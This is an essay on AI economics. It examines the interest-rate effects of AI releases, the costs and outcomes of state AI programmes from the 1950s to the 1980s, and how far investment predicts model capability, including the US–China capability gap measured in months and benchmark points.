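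One explanation is that AI raises the wealth of people who already save much of their income, which increases demand for safe assets. Another is that faster growth would make US government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the value of that debt by $1.3 trillion, and would lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully accounted for it. But the price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around the releases, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

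The saving explanation better fits another result. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. Profits from a closed model go mainly to its owners, who are likely to save them, while the gains from an open model may spread more widely.

Whichever explanation is right, the event study makes low interest rates weaker evidence that investors expect little from AI, since good news about AI can apparently lower yields. Chow and colleagues could answer, consistently with the data, that the releases brought news of moderate gains and that rates would still rise sharply if investors came to expect 30% growth.

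### Why rates rose

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, study the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Many estimates put its rise since 2020 at about one percentage point. They find that the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23–0.35 points around AI releases, so AI news doesn't explain the rise. News about government deficits explains about a fifth of it, and US Federal Reserve meetings explain none. The AI result is not independent support for Andrews and Farboodi, because both studies use the same kind of release dates.

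Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI will push interest rates up or down. Governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate of interest, because companies will want more capital and households will save less. The chair, Kevin Warsh, argues that AI will hold down inflation by expanding what the economy can produce, which would leave room for lower rates.

Halperin thinks that AI companies' own borrowing is also probably raising interest rates already. A study of release dates would mostly miss this effect, because companies borrow all year round. If he is right, the AI boom is making other investment more expensive, and the costs of housing and power plants would rise proportionally more than the cost of the chips that the companies are borrowing to buy. Under the user cost formula, the rise in the ten-year real yield since November 2025 would add about 3% to the yearly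 cost of chips and 10% to that of a building, if investors pass it on in full.

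## What state AI programmes before 2012 cost and produced

Governments have paid for AI research since the 1950s, and several of their programmes ended long enough ago to compare what they cost with what came of them. These are the best known:

| Programme | Years | Public money at the time | Rough value in 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation | 1953–65 | $19.8 million | $220 million |
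| Japan's Fifth Generation | 1982–92 | ¥54 billion | ¥70 billion |
| US Strategic Computing | 1983–93 | $1.0 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Britain's Alvey programme | 1983–88 | £200 million | £650 million |
| Europe's ESPRIT, first phase | 1984–88 | 750 million ECU (the euro's forerunner) | €2 billion |

The last column adjusts for consumer price inflation, assuming each government spent the whole sum in the programme's middle year. The programmes were small by current standards. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together now spend the equivalent of the Strategic Computing budget in less than two days.

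### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In the 1950s American agencies wanted computers to translate Russian science into English. After funding research for about a decade, they asked the National Academy of Sciences whether to continue, and it appointed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC's report, concluded that there was no shortage of translation. About 500 translators were registered for work in Washington, and the employment service had no requests for a full-time translator.

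According to *ALPAC*, a historian's account (Hutchins, 1996), the committee also found machine translation slow and its output poor. People took about twice as long to read unedited machine output as a good human translation, so human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. The Air Force's machine translation service took 109 days per document because people had to edit and prepare the results.

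The National Academies' appendix *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research* lists $11.9 million from the armed forces, $6.6 million from the National Science Foundation and $1.3 million from the CIA. The total of $19,806,696 excludes $305,000 that the CIA passed through the foundation to Georgetown University. Hutchins thinks American research on machine translation cost only $12–13 million. The list includes $1.4 million for linguistics at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation, and up to two-thirds of the Air Force's money may have been spent on computer equipment.

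Most federal funding for machine translation then stopped for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) named the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few American institutions still working on it. But the report gets more blame for this than it deserves. Georgetown's project had already lost its funding in 1963, and the Air Force's yearly spending had fallen from $1.5 million in 1959 to $600,000 in 1963, before jumping in 1964. The committee's chairman, John Pierce, proposed spending $2.5–3 million a year on the study of language with computers, which was more than the agencies had spent on machine translation in an average year.

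*Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, a chapter of the National Academies' report, describes the research's effect on linguistics as by far its most important result. Computers worked through every possible grammatical reading of ordinary sentences, which showed linguists how many of those sentences were ambiguous. Hutchins doubts that linguistics owed machine translation as much as the committee thought. He also points to a practical result. Peter Toma left the Georgetown project in 1962 and built a forerunner of SYSTRAN, a later commercial translation system.

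### The Lighthill report

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in the field. He argued that AI's successes came from older disciplines, and he was especially critical of robotics. Public funding for AI in Britain then shrank to a few university groups. Historians usually describe that cut without giving a figure, so it can't be compared with the others.

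The report also influenced American funding, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The Defense Department set up its own review, and its research agency, DARPA, moved money from robotics to work with a direct military use. People often call this period the first "AI winter", meaning a fall in funding and interest after AI failed to meet expectations. In the United States, the purpose of the funding may have changed more than the amount. The National Research Council finds that DARPA's payments to the three leading universities hardly fell as the agency demanded more practical results. But Robert Kahn, who later ran DARPA's computing office, believed that budget cuts in the mid-1970s had left good researchers short of money.

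### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began the Fifth Generation project in 1982. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an overview by Koichi Furukawa, a Japanese computer scientist who worked on the project. The project aimed to build a computer with a thousand processors that would reason from stored facts and rules at 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second. An inference is a step such as concluding that Socrates is mortal because he is a man and all men are mortal. The researchers used logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows.

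MITI paid the full cost, which was about ¥8 billion in the first three years, ¥22 billion in the next four, ¥21 billion in 1989–91 and ¥3.6 billion in 1992. Tech Monitor reported a budget of about $240 million for 1989–92, or roughly ¥30 billion at the time, so the final stage cost about a fifth less than planned.

The cost in dollars is less certain. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, which implies a rate of ¥130 to the dollar throughout. A 1992 New York Times story, which San José State University reproduces, gives a similar figure of $400 million. But a dollar was worth about ¥240 in the project's early years. Converting each stage's spending at then-current rates gives about $350 million, or nearly $1 billion at today's American prices. Adjusting the yen for Japanese inflation and then converting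 at ¥150 to the dollar gives less than half that inflation-adjusted figure.

ICOT, the institute that ran the project, built five models of its parallel computer. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing* describes one with 512 processors and one with 256. *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) reports that ICOT's theorem-proving program sped up almost in proportion to the number of processors and settled some open problems in algebra.

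However, most of the software ran only on ICOT's own machines. MITI spent another ¥2.6 billion on a two-year project to make it run on ordinary computers. By late 1993 a single commercial workstation could run it at 3.7 million inferences a second. If their speeds simply added up, 27 such workstations would have reached the lower end of the target for the thousand-processor machine.

A MITI-appointed committee found the project's results academically strong but too far from market needs for companies to sell them within a few years. Foreign reviewers were more favourable. *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992) calls the project an outstanding success, although it puts the economic impact so far at "probably close to zero". *Report on FGCS Project* (Gallaire) praises the science, but Gallaire had expected some of the technology to be in use by the end of the project.

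These reviewers were not neutral. Bibel had given an invited lecture at the project's first conference, and Gallaire had run a European laboratory with a similar approach. The reviewers spoke at a workshop that Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, describes as psychological warfare against the two MITI officials present, conducted by logic programmers who wanted ICOT to stay open. Their criticisms therefore deserve more weight than their praise. Most of them thought the hardware mattered less in the long run than the software, and some called the large investment in hardware a mistake. Another review, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, blames the schedule, because nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance.

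Scholars disagree about whether commercial failure counts against the project. Nakamura and Shibuya argue in *Japan's technology policy* (1996) that the project's goal was basic research for the benefit of the world, not the competitiveness of Japanese industry. Furukawa's overview supports them, describing planners who wanted to contribute something new instead of catching up with foreign technology. But MITI also promised a prototype that would understand human speech and run 500 times as fast as the best conventional mainframes, and the project fell well short of that.

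### Strategic Computing

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which began in 1983, aimed to produce computers that could see, hear, speak and reason. Kahn wanted to fund the underlying research and see where it led. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would never pay for that. He instead built the proposal around three military systems: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy.

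DARPA planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on its Strategic Computing programme. The standard history, Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), puts the actual cost at $1,000,417,775.68, based on records that Roland obtained through a freedom of information request. The figure is less exact than it looks, because the records don't show whether the sums are obligations or payments. Money for secret programmes also moved in and out of the budget, though a former DARPA manager estimated that the inflows and outflows roughly cancelled out.

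Strategic Computing also funded work outside AI, including chips and general-purpose computers. The National Research Council gives federal spending on AI research with and without the programme, and the difference for 1984–88 is $435 million. This is very close to half of the programme's total, for a period covering half of its life, so the figures probably count the whole programme as AI.

Roland and Shiman describe very mixed results:

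| Part of the programme | Result |
|---|---|
| Speech and language | Researchers met or exceeded the goals |
| Vision | Programs could not reliably make sense of a scene |
| Expert systems | Useful for planning, but no general-purpose version worked |
| Self-driving vehicle | DARPA cancelled it, though related research continued |
| Pilot's assistant | DARPA cancelled it after some useful parts |
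| Battle planning | The Navy got two working systems |
| Parallel computers | They worked, but were hard to program for most tasks |

An expert system applies rules that programmers have collected from human specialists. One such system, logistics software called DART, is said to have repaid everything the programme spent on AI when it was used in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim without a calculation, so it is best treated as an anecdote from the field.

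Alex Roland and Philip Shiman conclude in their history of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme that it failed because its parts were never combined into intelligent machines. The programme went through at least eight management schemes in ten years. They still think it probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme. No official review tested that judgement, because DARPA let the programme's name disappear and moved on to high-performance computing. DARPA had commissioned the history but withdrew its support before the book was finished.

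### Spending out of fear

Britain's Alvey programme began in 1983 with £350 million over five years, £200 million from the government and the rest from companies. ESPRIT, the European Community's information technology programme, began in 1984, and its first phase had 1.5 billion ECU, half of it from the Community. Both programmes paid companies and universities to do joint research on chips and software as well as AI, so neither total is for AI alone.

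The official evaluation of Alvey, published in 1991, found good technical work and lasting cooperation, but no improvement in the competitive position of British industry. Under ESPRIT, companies in different countries likewise learned to work together, but Europe continued to lose ground in computers and chips.

Japan's Fifth Generation plans certainly made it easier to ask for money. Roland and Shiman write that many in Congress found the plans more alarming than the Soviet Union, and that American researchers used the alarm to get more funding. Bibel goes further and calls both programmes a direct consequence of the Fifth Generation. That is too strong for ESPRIT, because the European Commission was already discussing joint research with large electronics firms around 1980.

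MITI actually spent only ¥8 billion (about $33 million) in 1982–84, while the United States put $49 million into Strategic Computing in 1984 alone. Other governments were reacting more to Japan's announcement, and to the reputation of its car and electronics makers, than to its budget. Part of each budget outside Japan therefore reflected a fear of falling behind, so the four programmes of the 1980s are not four independent judgements that AI was promising.

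The fear turned out to be exaggerated. Roland and Shiman find that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade. They give Strategic Computing only some of the credit for this, because by some accounts Japan had chosen the wrong approach before the Americans responded.

### The market for Lisp machines

Strategic Computing also attracted private money. Venture capitalists backed companies that sold expert systems and others that built Lisp machines. These were expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research. By the late 1980s, ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could do the same work for less, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. DARPA had been buying Lisp machines for its researchers just as the field was switching to workstations.

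Expert systems were brittle. A small change in knowledge or practice could make a system's rules useless until somebody rewrote them by hand. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two start-ups that Strategic Computing supported, retreated to their earlier niches.

At first, this second AI winter mainly affected private funding. Federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council. Stanford HAI's and the OECD's series on private AI funding start only in 2012–13, so they can't be used to measure the fall. Expert systems remained in use after investors lost enthusiasm for them. In 1997 more than 12,000 were in use as stand-alone products, and the North American market was worth roughly $250 million a year.

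### Neural networks on small grants

Most of the money went to programs that followed rules or logic people had written. Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, got much less. People working on Strategic Computing came across them in the late 1980s, when they were briefly fashionable. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small network to steer NavLab, the university's experimental van, whose development DARPA had supported.

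Canada became the best-known home for this work. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which gets much of its money from governments, helped bring the British researcher Geoffrey Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it started a neural network programme, directed by Hinton, with members including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The programme's cost is poorly documented, but it must have been far lower than that of the Fifth Generation, because it paid mainly for meetings and part of its members' research, and not for purpose-built computers or industrial contractors.

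In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. They trained it on two video-game graphics cards that cost a few hundred dollars each. That result started the current boom in neural networks.

### The wrong method, or a slow return?

The argument that the big programmes spent their money on the wrong method is strongest for the Fifth Generation, whose planners chose logic programming at the start and stayed with it for eleven years. But the same money might have achieved little if it had gone to neural networks in 1982, because the 2012 network needed fast graphics cards and more than a million labelled images, and neither existed in the 1980s. Pomerleau's network could follow a road, but no amount of funding would have let him train one on the scale of the 2012 network.

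A more favourable view is that the programmes trained people and built tools that proved useful later. The strongest evidence for this is speech recognition. DARPA spent about $3 million a year on it from 1971 to 1976, then dropped the planned second phase after a dispute over whether the best system had met its goals. James Baker, one of the project's researchers, had built an unusual program that used statistics on which sounds and words tend to follow one another, instead of rules about grammar and meaning. He and his wife Janet founded Dragon Systems in 1982, won DARPA contracts from 1986 and in 1997 released a program that could take ordinary dictation. That product came 26 years after the first grants, so an assessment of the project in 1976 would have missed it.

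The case for crediting state AI programmes with advances in chips and networks is weaker. Strategic Computing paid for MOSIS, a service that made small batches of chips for university researchers, and Roland and Shiman count this among the programme's clearest successes. But the programme's managers left out computer networking until the late 1980s, by which time the National Science Foundation had taken the lead. The 2012 result used chips from a company that sold them to gamers.

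The benefits of training people are harder to trace. Uchida reports that about 30 Fifth Generation researchers moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993, and Gallaire expected Japanese companies to use skills from the project when they built parallel computers. Some of these people would have had good careers in computing anyway, so not everything they did later was due to the project. Researchers can also leave the country that trained them. Hinton did his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, while British support for AI was shrinking, and Canada got much of the benefit.

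On balance, the view that state AI programmes bring slow returns is better supported for the United States than for Japan. DARPA funded several approaches at once, including statistical speech recognition, so some could succeed even if others failed. Japan's Fifth Generation programme relied on fewer approaches.

But these programmes are a poor sample. Historians write about the Fifth Generation because it promised so much and disappointed so publicly. MITI's earlier pattern recognition project, which had about ¥22 billion over the ten years from 1971, did more for the companies involved but is now largely forgotten. CIFAR's programme, by contrast, is famous only because it succeeded. Many other small grants of the same period went to ideas that led nowhere, and nobody lists them. A fair comparison of large and small programmes would have to start from everything that governments funded in,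 say, 1985.

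## Whether past investment predicts future capability

The early state programmes are too poor a sample to show whether money buys capable AI. The current boom is a better test, because researchers now run models from different countries through the same tests and estimate how much computing went into many of them. People who judge a country's future AI by its past spending rely on an argument like this:

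1. Recorded investment tracks real inputs, chiefly computing power.
2. More computing power produces more capable models.
3. This relation will hold in future.
4. The gains stay in the country that paid.
5. So the countries that have invested most will have the most capable AI.

### Does money track computing power?

For the world as a whole, past investment seems to predict future capability. Stanford HAI reports that AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, closely following investment, and reached the equivalent of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025. But part of this match results from the method, because the capacity estimates are based on chip makers' revenue and financial disclosures. Data for some manufacturers also begin only in 2024, which exaggerates the growth.

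The link is looser for single countries. American private AI investment in 2025 was 23 times China's, according to Quid. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it identified and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. The sample covers only a small part of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners may prefer not to advertise theirs, so the true ratio could be quite different, though it is unlikely to be anywhere near 23.

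The number of data centres in a country is a worse predictor of its AI capability than the amount it invests. China has 449 data centres, fewer than Germany or Britain, yet it produces far more leading models than either. Stanford HAI warns that such counts do not measure how large the buildings are or what is in them.

### What more computing buys

A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as its developer uses more computing power to train it. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next piece of a text. The results followed a power law:

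error = k × C^(−0.05)

If a model's error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing used in training, then using 23 times as much computing reduces the error to 23^(−0.05) = 0.855 of what it was, a fall of 14.5%. Halving the error would take about a million times as much computing.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) added a minimum error to the formula, because no model can predict text perfectly. The error above this minimum falls faster than in the earlier formula, but the minimum makes up most of the total. A developer who already trains with 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, would lower the total error by only about 4% by using 23 times as many.

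A small fall in error can still matter a great deal. Suppose a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61%. The scaling laws are good evidence that more computing power improves models, but they don't show how useful the improvement is.

Epoch AI publishes estimates of the computing used to train AI models, along with their scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The last column below roughly converts that computing to dollars, assuming that H100 chips run at 40% of their rated speed and rent for $2 an hour.

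| Model | Released | Training operations | Index score | Rough cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 | $29 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 | $6 million |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 | $490 million |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 | $7 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 | $690 million |
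| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 | $92 million |

Grok 3 used 88 times as much computing as DeepSeek-R1 and scored about the same. That comparison favors DeepSeek because R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and the tested version of Grok 3 was not. Grok 4 and Qwen3 Thinking are both reasoning models from the same month. Grok 4 used roughly 100 times as much computing as Qwen3 Thinking and scored 2 points higher, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the computing, though Epoch AI labels the computing estimates for both models speculative.

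The amount of computing used in a single training run is a weak guide to how good the model will be. The run is also a small part of what a model costs. DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million for V3, the model R1 was built on, excluded earlier research and experiments. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, more than 170 times the rough estimate for GPT-5's training run. The rest of that spending went on experiments, other models and answering users' questions.

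### How long a spending lead lasts

Developers need less computing every year to get the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), an Epoch AI study, analysed more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. The study also found that growth in computing contributed more to progress over the period than better methods did. This finding is about the best statistical support for the second step of the argument.

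If a follower's computing stays fixed, the time it needs to match what the leader can do today is

years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

At a gain of 2.8-fold a year, a follower would need three years to close a 23-fold gap to the leader's current level. But followers also buy more chips. If the follower's computing grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, its combined gain is about 9.3-fold a year and it needs only 17 months. The leader will have advanced by then, so these figures estimate how far behind the follower is, not when it will overtake the leader.

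| Measure of the American lead | Ratio | Expected Chinese lag | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in 2025 | 23 | 17 months | 13–21 months |
| Private investment in 2024 | 12 | 13 months | 10–17 months |
| Computing in large clusters in early 2025 | 5 | 9 months | 7–11 months |

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The estimate based on the computing ratio comes closest to this lag, probably partly by luck, since it assumes that Chinese computing grew at the world rate and that developers in both countries use computing equally well.

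### What a 2.7% gap means

The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 23-fold difference in private investment between the United States and China with a difference of only 2.7% between their best models. The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Arena converts the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

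The number with a meaning is the difference of 39 points. The standard rating formula converts it into an expected win rate:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 0.556

Ignoring ties, voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The 2.7% gap is 39 points divided by a rating of 1,464, and it is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every Arena rating would shrink the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4%, but the win rate would stay at about 56%.

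The Next Web also says the gap collapsed from 17.5–31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7%. The earlier figures are differences in benchmark scores, while the 2.7% is a percentage of an Arena rating, so they can't be compared.

Other percentages in the press have similar problems. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, that the gap was 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the year before. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, "the lowest on record". That can't be a record low on every test, since the gap on Arena was five points, or 0.4%, in February 2025. Even on a test with a real zero, the percentage depends on the test's difficulty. Two models that score 90 and 95 on an easy test, a gap of about 5%, might score 10 and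 20 on a hard one, a gap of 50%.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, also rates models on a points scale, but it bases the ratings on tasks that a model either solves or doesn't. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high, so it has a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. This contrasts with the near-tie on Arena, where many votes probably concern everyday questions that both models answer well.

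### The gap in months

Measuring the gap in time avoids meaningless percentages but requires choosing a date to count from. New models appear every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The lag is eight months counting from the weaker American model and two months counting from the stronger one. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 105 in April, which makes the lag five months. For this reason, scaling01 prefers fitted lines in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

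CAISI fits lines to its results and finds DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, matches a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on computer hacking and found a shorter lag on narrow tasks than on long ones, according to results quoted in Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, puts a July model from the Chinese company Moonshot at least four months behind, and more likely six.

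| Chinese model | Released | Judged by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI, five fields | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI, overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | UK AISI, 70 narrow hacking tests | 4.3 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | UK AISI, a long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | thezvi, overall judgement | 4–6 months |

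Epoch AI finds a four-month lag for 2026, but this is the lag of open models behind closed ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese. The average gap was 8 index points. The best models had been gaining 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months. The four-month lag and the 8-point gap can both be right if the best models have been improving faster in 2026, at about 24 points a year. Thezvi makes the same point when he calls the months "denser now". The lag in months can therefore shrink while the gap in ability stays the same.

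The choice of test matters even more. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about two months behind instead of eight. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so its explanation is more convincing. Developers can choose public tests that suit their models, or train for them.

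How Kimi K3 compared with the leading American models varied widely by test. It tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In the same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the best models at hacking. The Decoder reports that it scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, against an average of 76% for the leading American models. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

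In autumn 2026, American and Chinese developers released new models, and harder tests appeared. GDPx has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 26 November 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. No other developer's model, including the Chinese ones tested, scored above 10.9%. On tax work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the best American model scored 10.8% and the best Chinese model 1.6%. The developers' nationality does not fully explain these gaps, because Google's models also do badly on both tests.

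Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag may reach nine months. Six to nine months is a fair summary of the lag in late 2026, though the gap is larger on difficult professional work and almost zero on Arena.

### Why 23 times the money bought so little

One reason is that the private investment figure leaves out some Chinese money, including guidance funds and capital raised on stock exchanges. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, so what it raised there will not count as private investment. But a fuller count also raises the American total. Adding 2025 capital expenditure by the four largest American technology companies to the American total, and annual averages for Alibaba and the guidance funds plus Tencent's 2024 spending to the Chinese total, gives a ratio of about 14 to 1. This estimate mixes years, counts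 some money twice and leaves out large Chinese spenders such as ByteDance, but it suggests that including the missing money reduces the ratio and still leaves a large gap.

Investment also takes time to improve models. Little of the money companies raised in 2025 could have done so by March 2026, since a data centre alone takes longer than that to build. It is therefore fairer to compare the models of early 2026 with the 2023 and 2024 investment ratios, which were about 9 and 12 to one.

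The gains from one country's investment also reach other countries. Chinese researchers can read American papers, and developers anywhere can download open models from either country. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for its customers, handles twice as much text a day as OpenAI's service for software developers did at the end of March. It also describes Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as good enough for much of the coding work that Anthropic sells. American companies can therefore benefit from some of what Z.ai and Moonshot spent while paying only to run the models.

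Developers can also train a model on a rival's answers, which is called distillation. This gives them some of the results of the rival's research without the cost. Thezvi thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled" and better on benchmarks than in practice. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain its poor hacking results. This is plausible because American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves fewer good answers to copy.

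If distillation explains much of the small gap, American spending did buy capability, but for China as well as the United States. The argument then fails at its fourth step, while its second is unaffected. Chinese progress would also depend partly on continued American spending and access to American models. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

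### Whether the relation will last

The link between spending and capability has changed once this decade. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have improved by 14 index points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. Reasoning models need a lot of computing power, but the change began with a new method, and nobody could have predicted it from the investment figures for 2023.

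A shortage of training data could change the relation between investment and capability again. Developers train models on human writing, and Stanford HAI cites an Epoch AI projection that they may use up the public supply between 2026 and 2032. Extra computing would then improve models less than it used to, because AI-generated text has so far not proved a full replacement in the main stage of training. Careful selection of data partly makes up for scarcity. Stanford HAI gives the example of an Olmo 3.1 model that has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than Grok 4 and comparable results on several tests. "Comparable" overstates the similarity, since Stanford HAI's chart for a mathematics contest shows an Olmo 3 model at 78% and Grok 4 at 93%.

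### Comparing countries and companies

Few countries produce leading models, so statistical comparisons between countries rest on little data. Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which its staff choose by hand for advances, historical importance or citations. For 2025, the list includes 50 models from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. The United States had 23 times China's private investment and 1.7 times as many notable models. If that relation held everywhere, a country that doubled its funding would get about 12% more models, but two countries are too few to establish it.

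The link is even weaker across years. Worldwide private investment in AI rose from $104 billion in 2023 to $345 billion in 2025, while the number of notable models fell from 119 to 95. The fall is partly due to Epoch AI continuing to add older models to its list. Each new model is also far more capable, so the count doesn't measure most of what the money bought.

Composite rankings can't settle the question either. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes Stanford's ranking of 36 countries, which combines 42 indicators using weights that a panel of experts helped to set. Investment is included in the ranking, so a country that raises more money rises even if its models don't improve. Investment estimates that rely on patents have the reverse problem, because they use an output of research to estimate the spending behind it.

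Meta plans to spend $135–145 billion on capital projects in 2026, while Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025. Yet in March 2026 Anthropic led Arena with 1,503 points, and Meta's best model had 1,335, below DeepSeek's 1,424. Much of Meta's money pays for social media, and its rating had been flat partly because it released few models. Its spending may also have needed more time to produce results, since a new Meta model later came fourth on Surge AI's tax test, ahead of every OpenAI model listed.

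Success also attracts money. Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it went public in January 2026. By mid-July, a month after it released GLM-5.2, it was worth about $65 billion and planned a second listing in Shanghai to raise more capital. A comparison of its funding with its models in a few years will find plenty of both, but any money from the Shanghai listing will have come after GLM-5.2.

Economists try to isolate the effect of investment on innovation by studying funding that increased for an unrelated reason. In *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, Kortum and Lerner (2000) used a 1979 change in American rules that let pension funds invest in venture capital. They estimate that venture capital equalled less than 3% of corporate R&D spending in 1983–92 but produced about 8% of industrial innovation. They measured innovation by patents and studied companies that were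 not AI developers, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI.

The American export controls on advanced chips are the closest thing to such an experiment in AI. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average. They might have been closer without the controls, but there is no comparison case to test this.

### The price of entry

Investment is a much better predictor of who can compete at all. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, the country that raised by far the most money. Companies produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and universities produced one. Universities have many skilled researchers, so cost is the obvious explanation.

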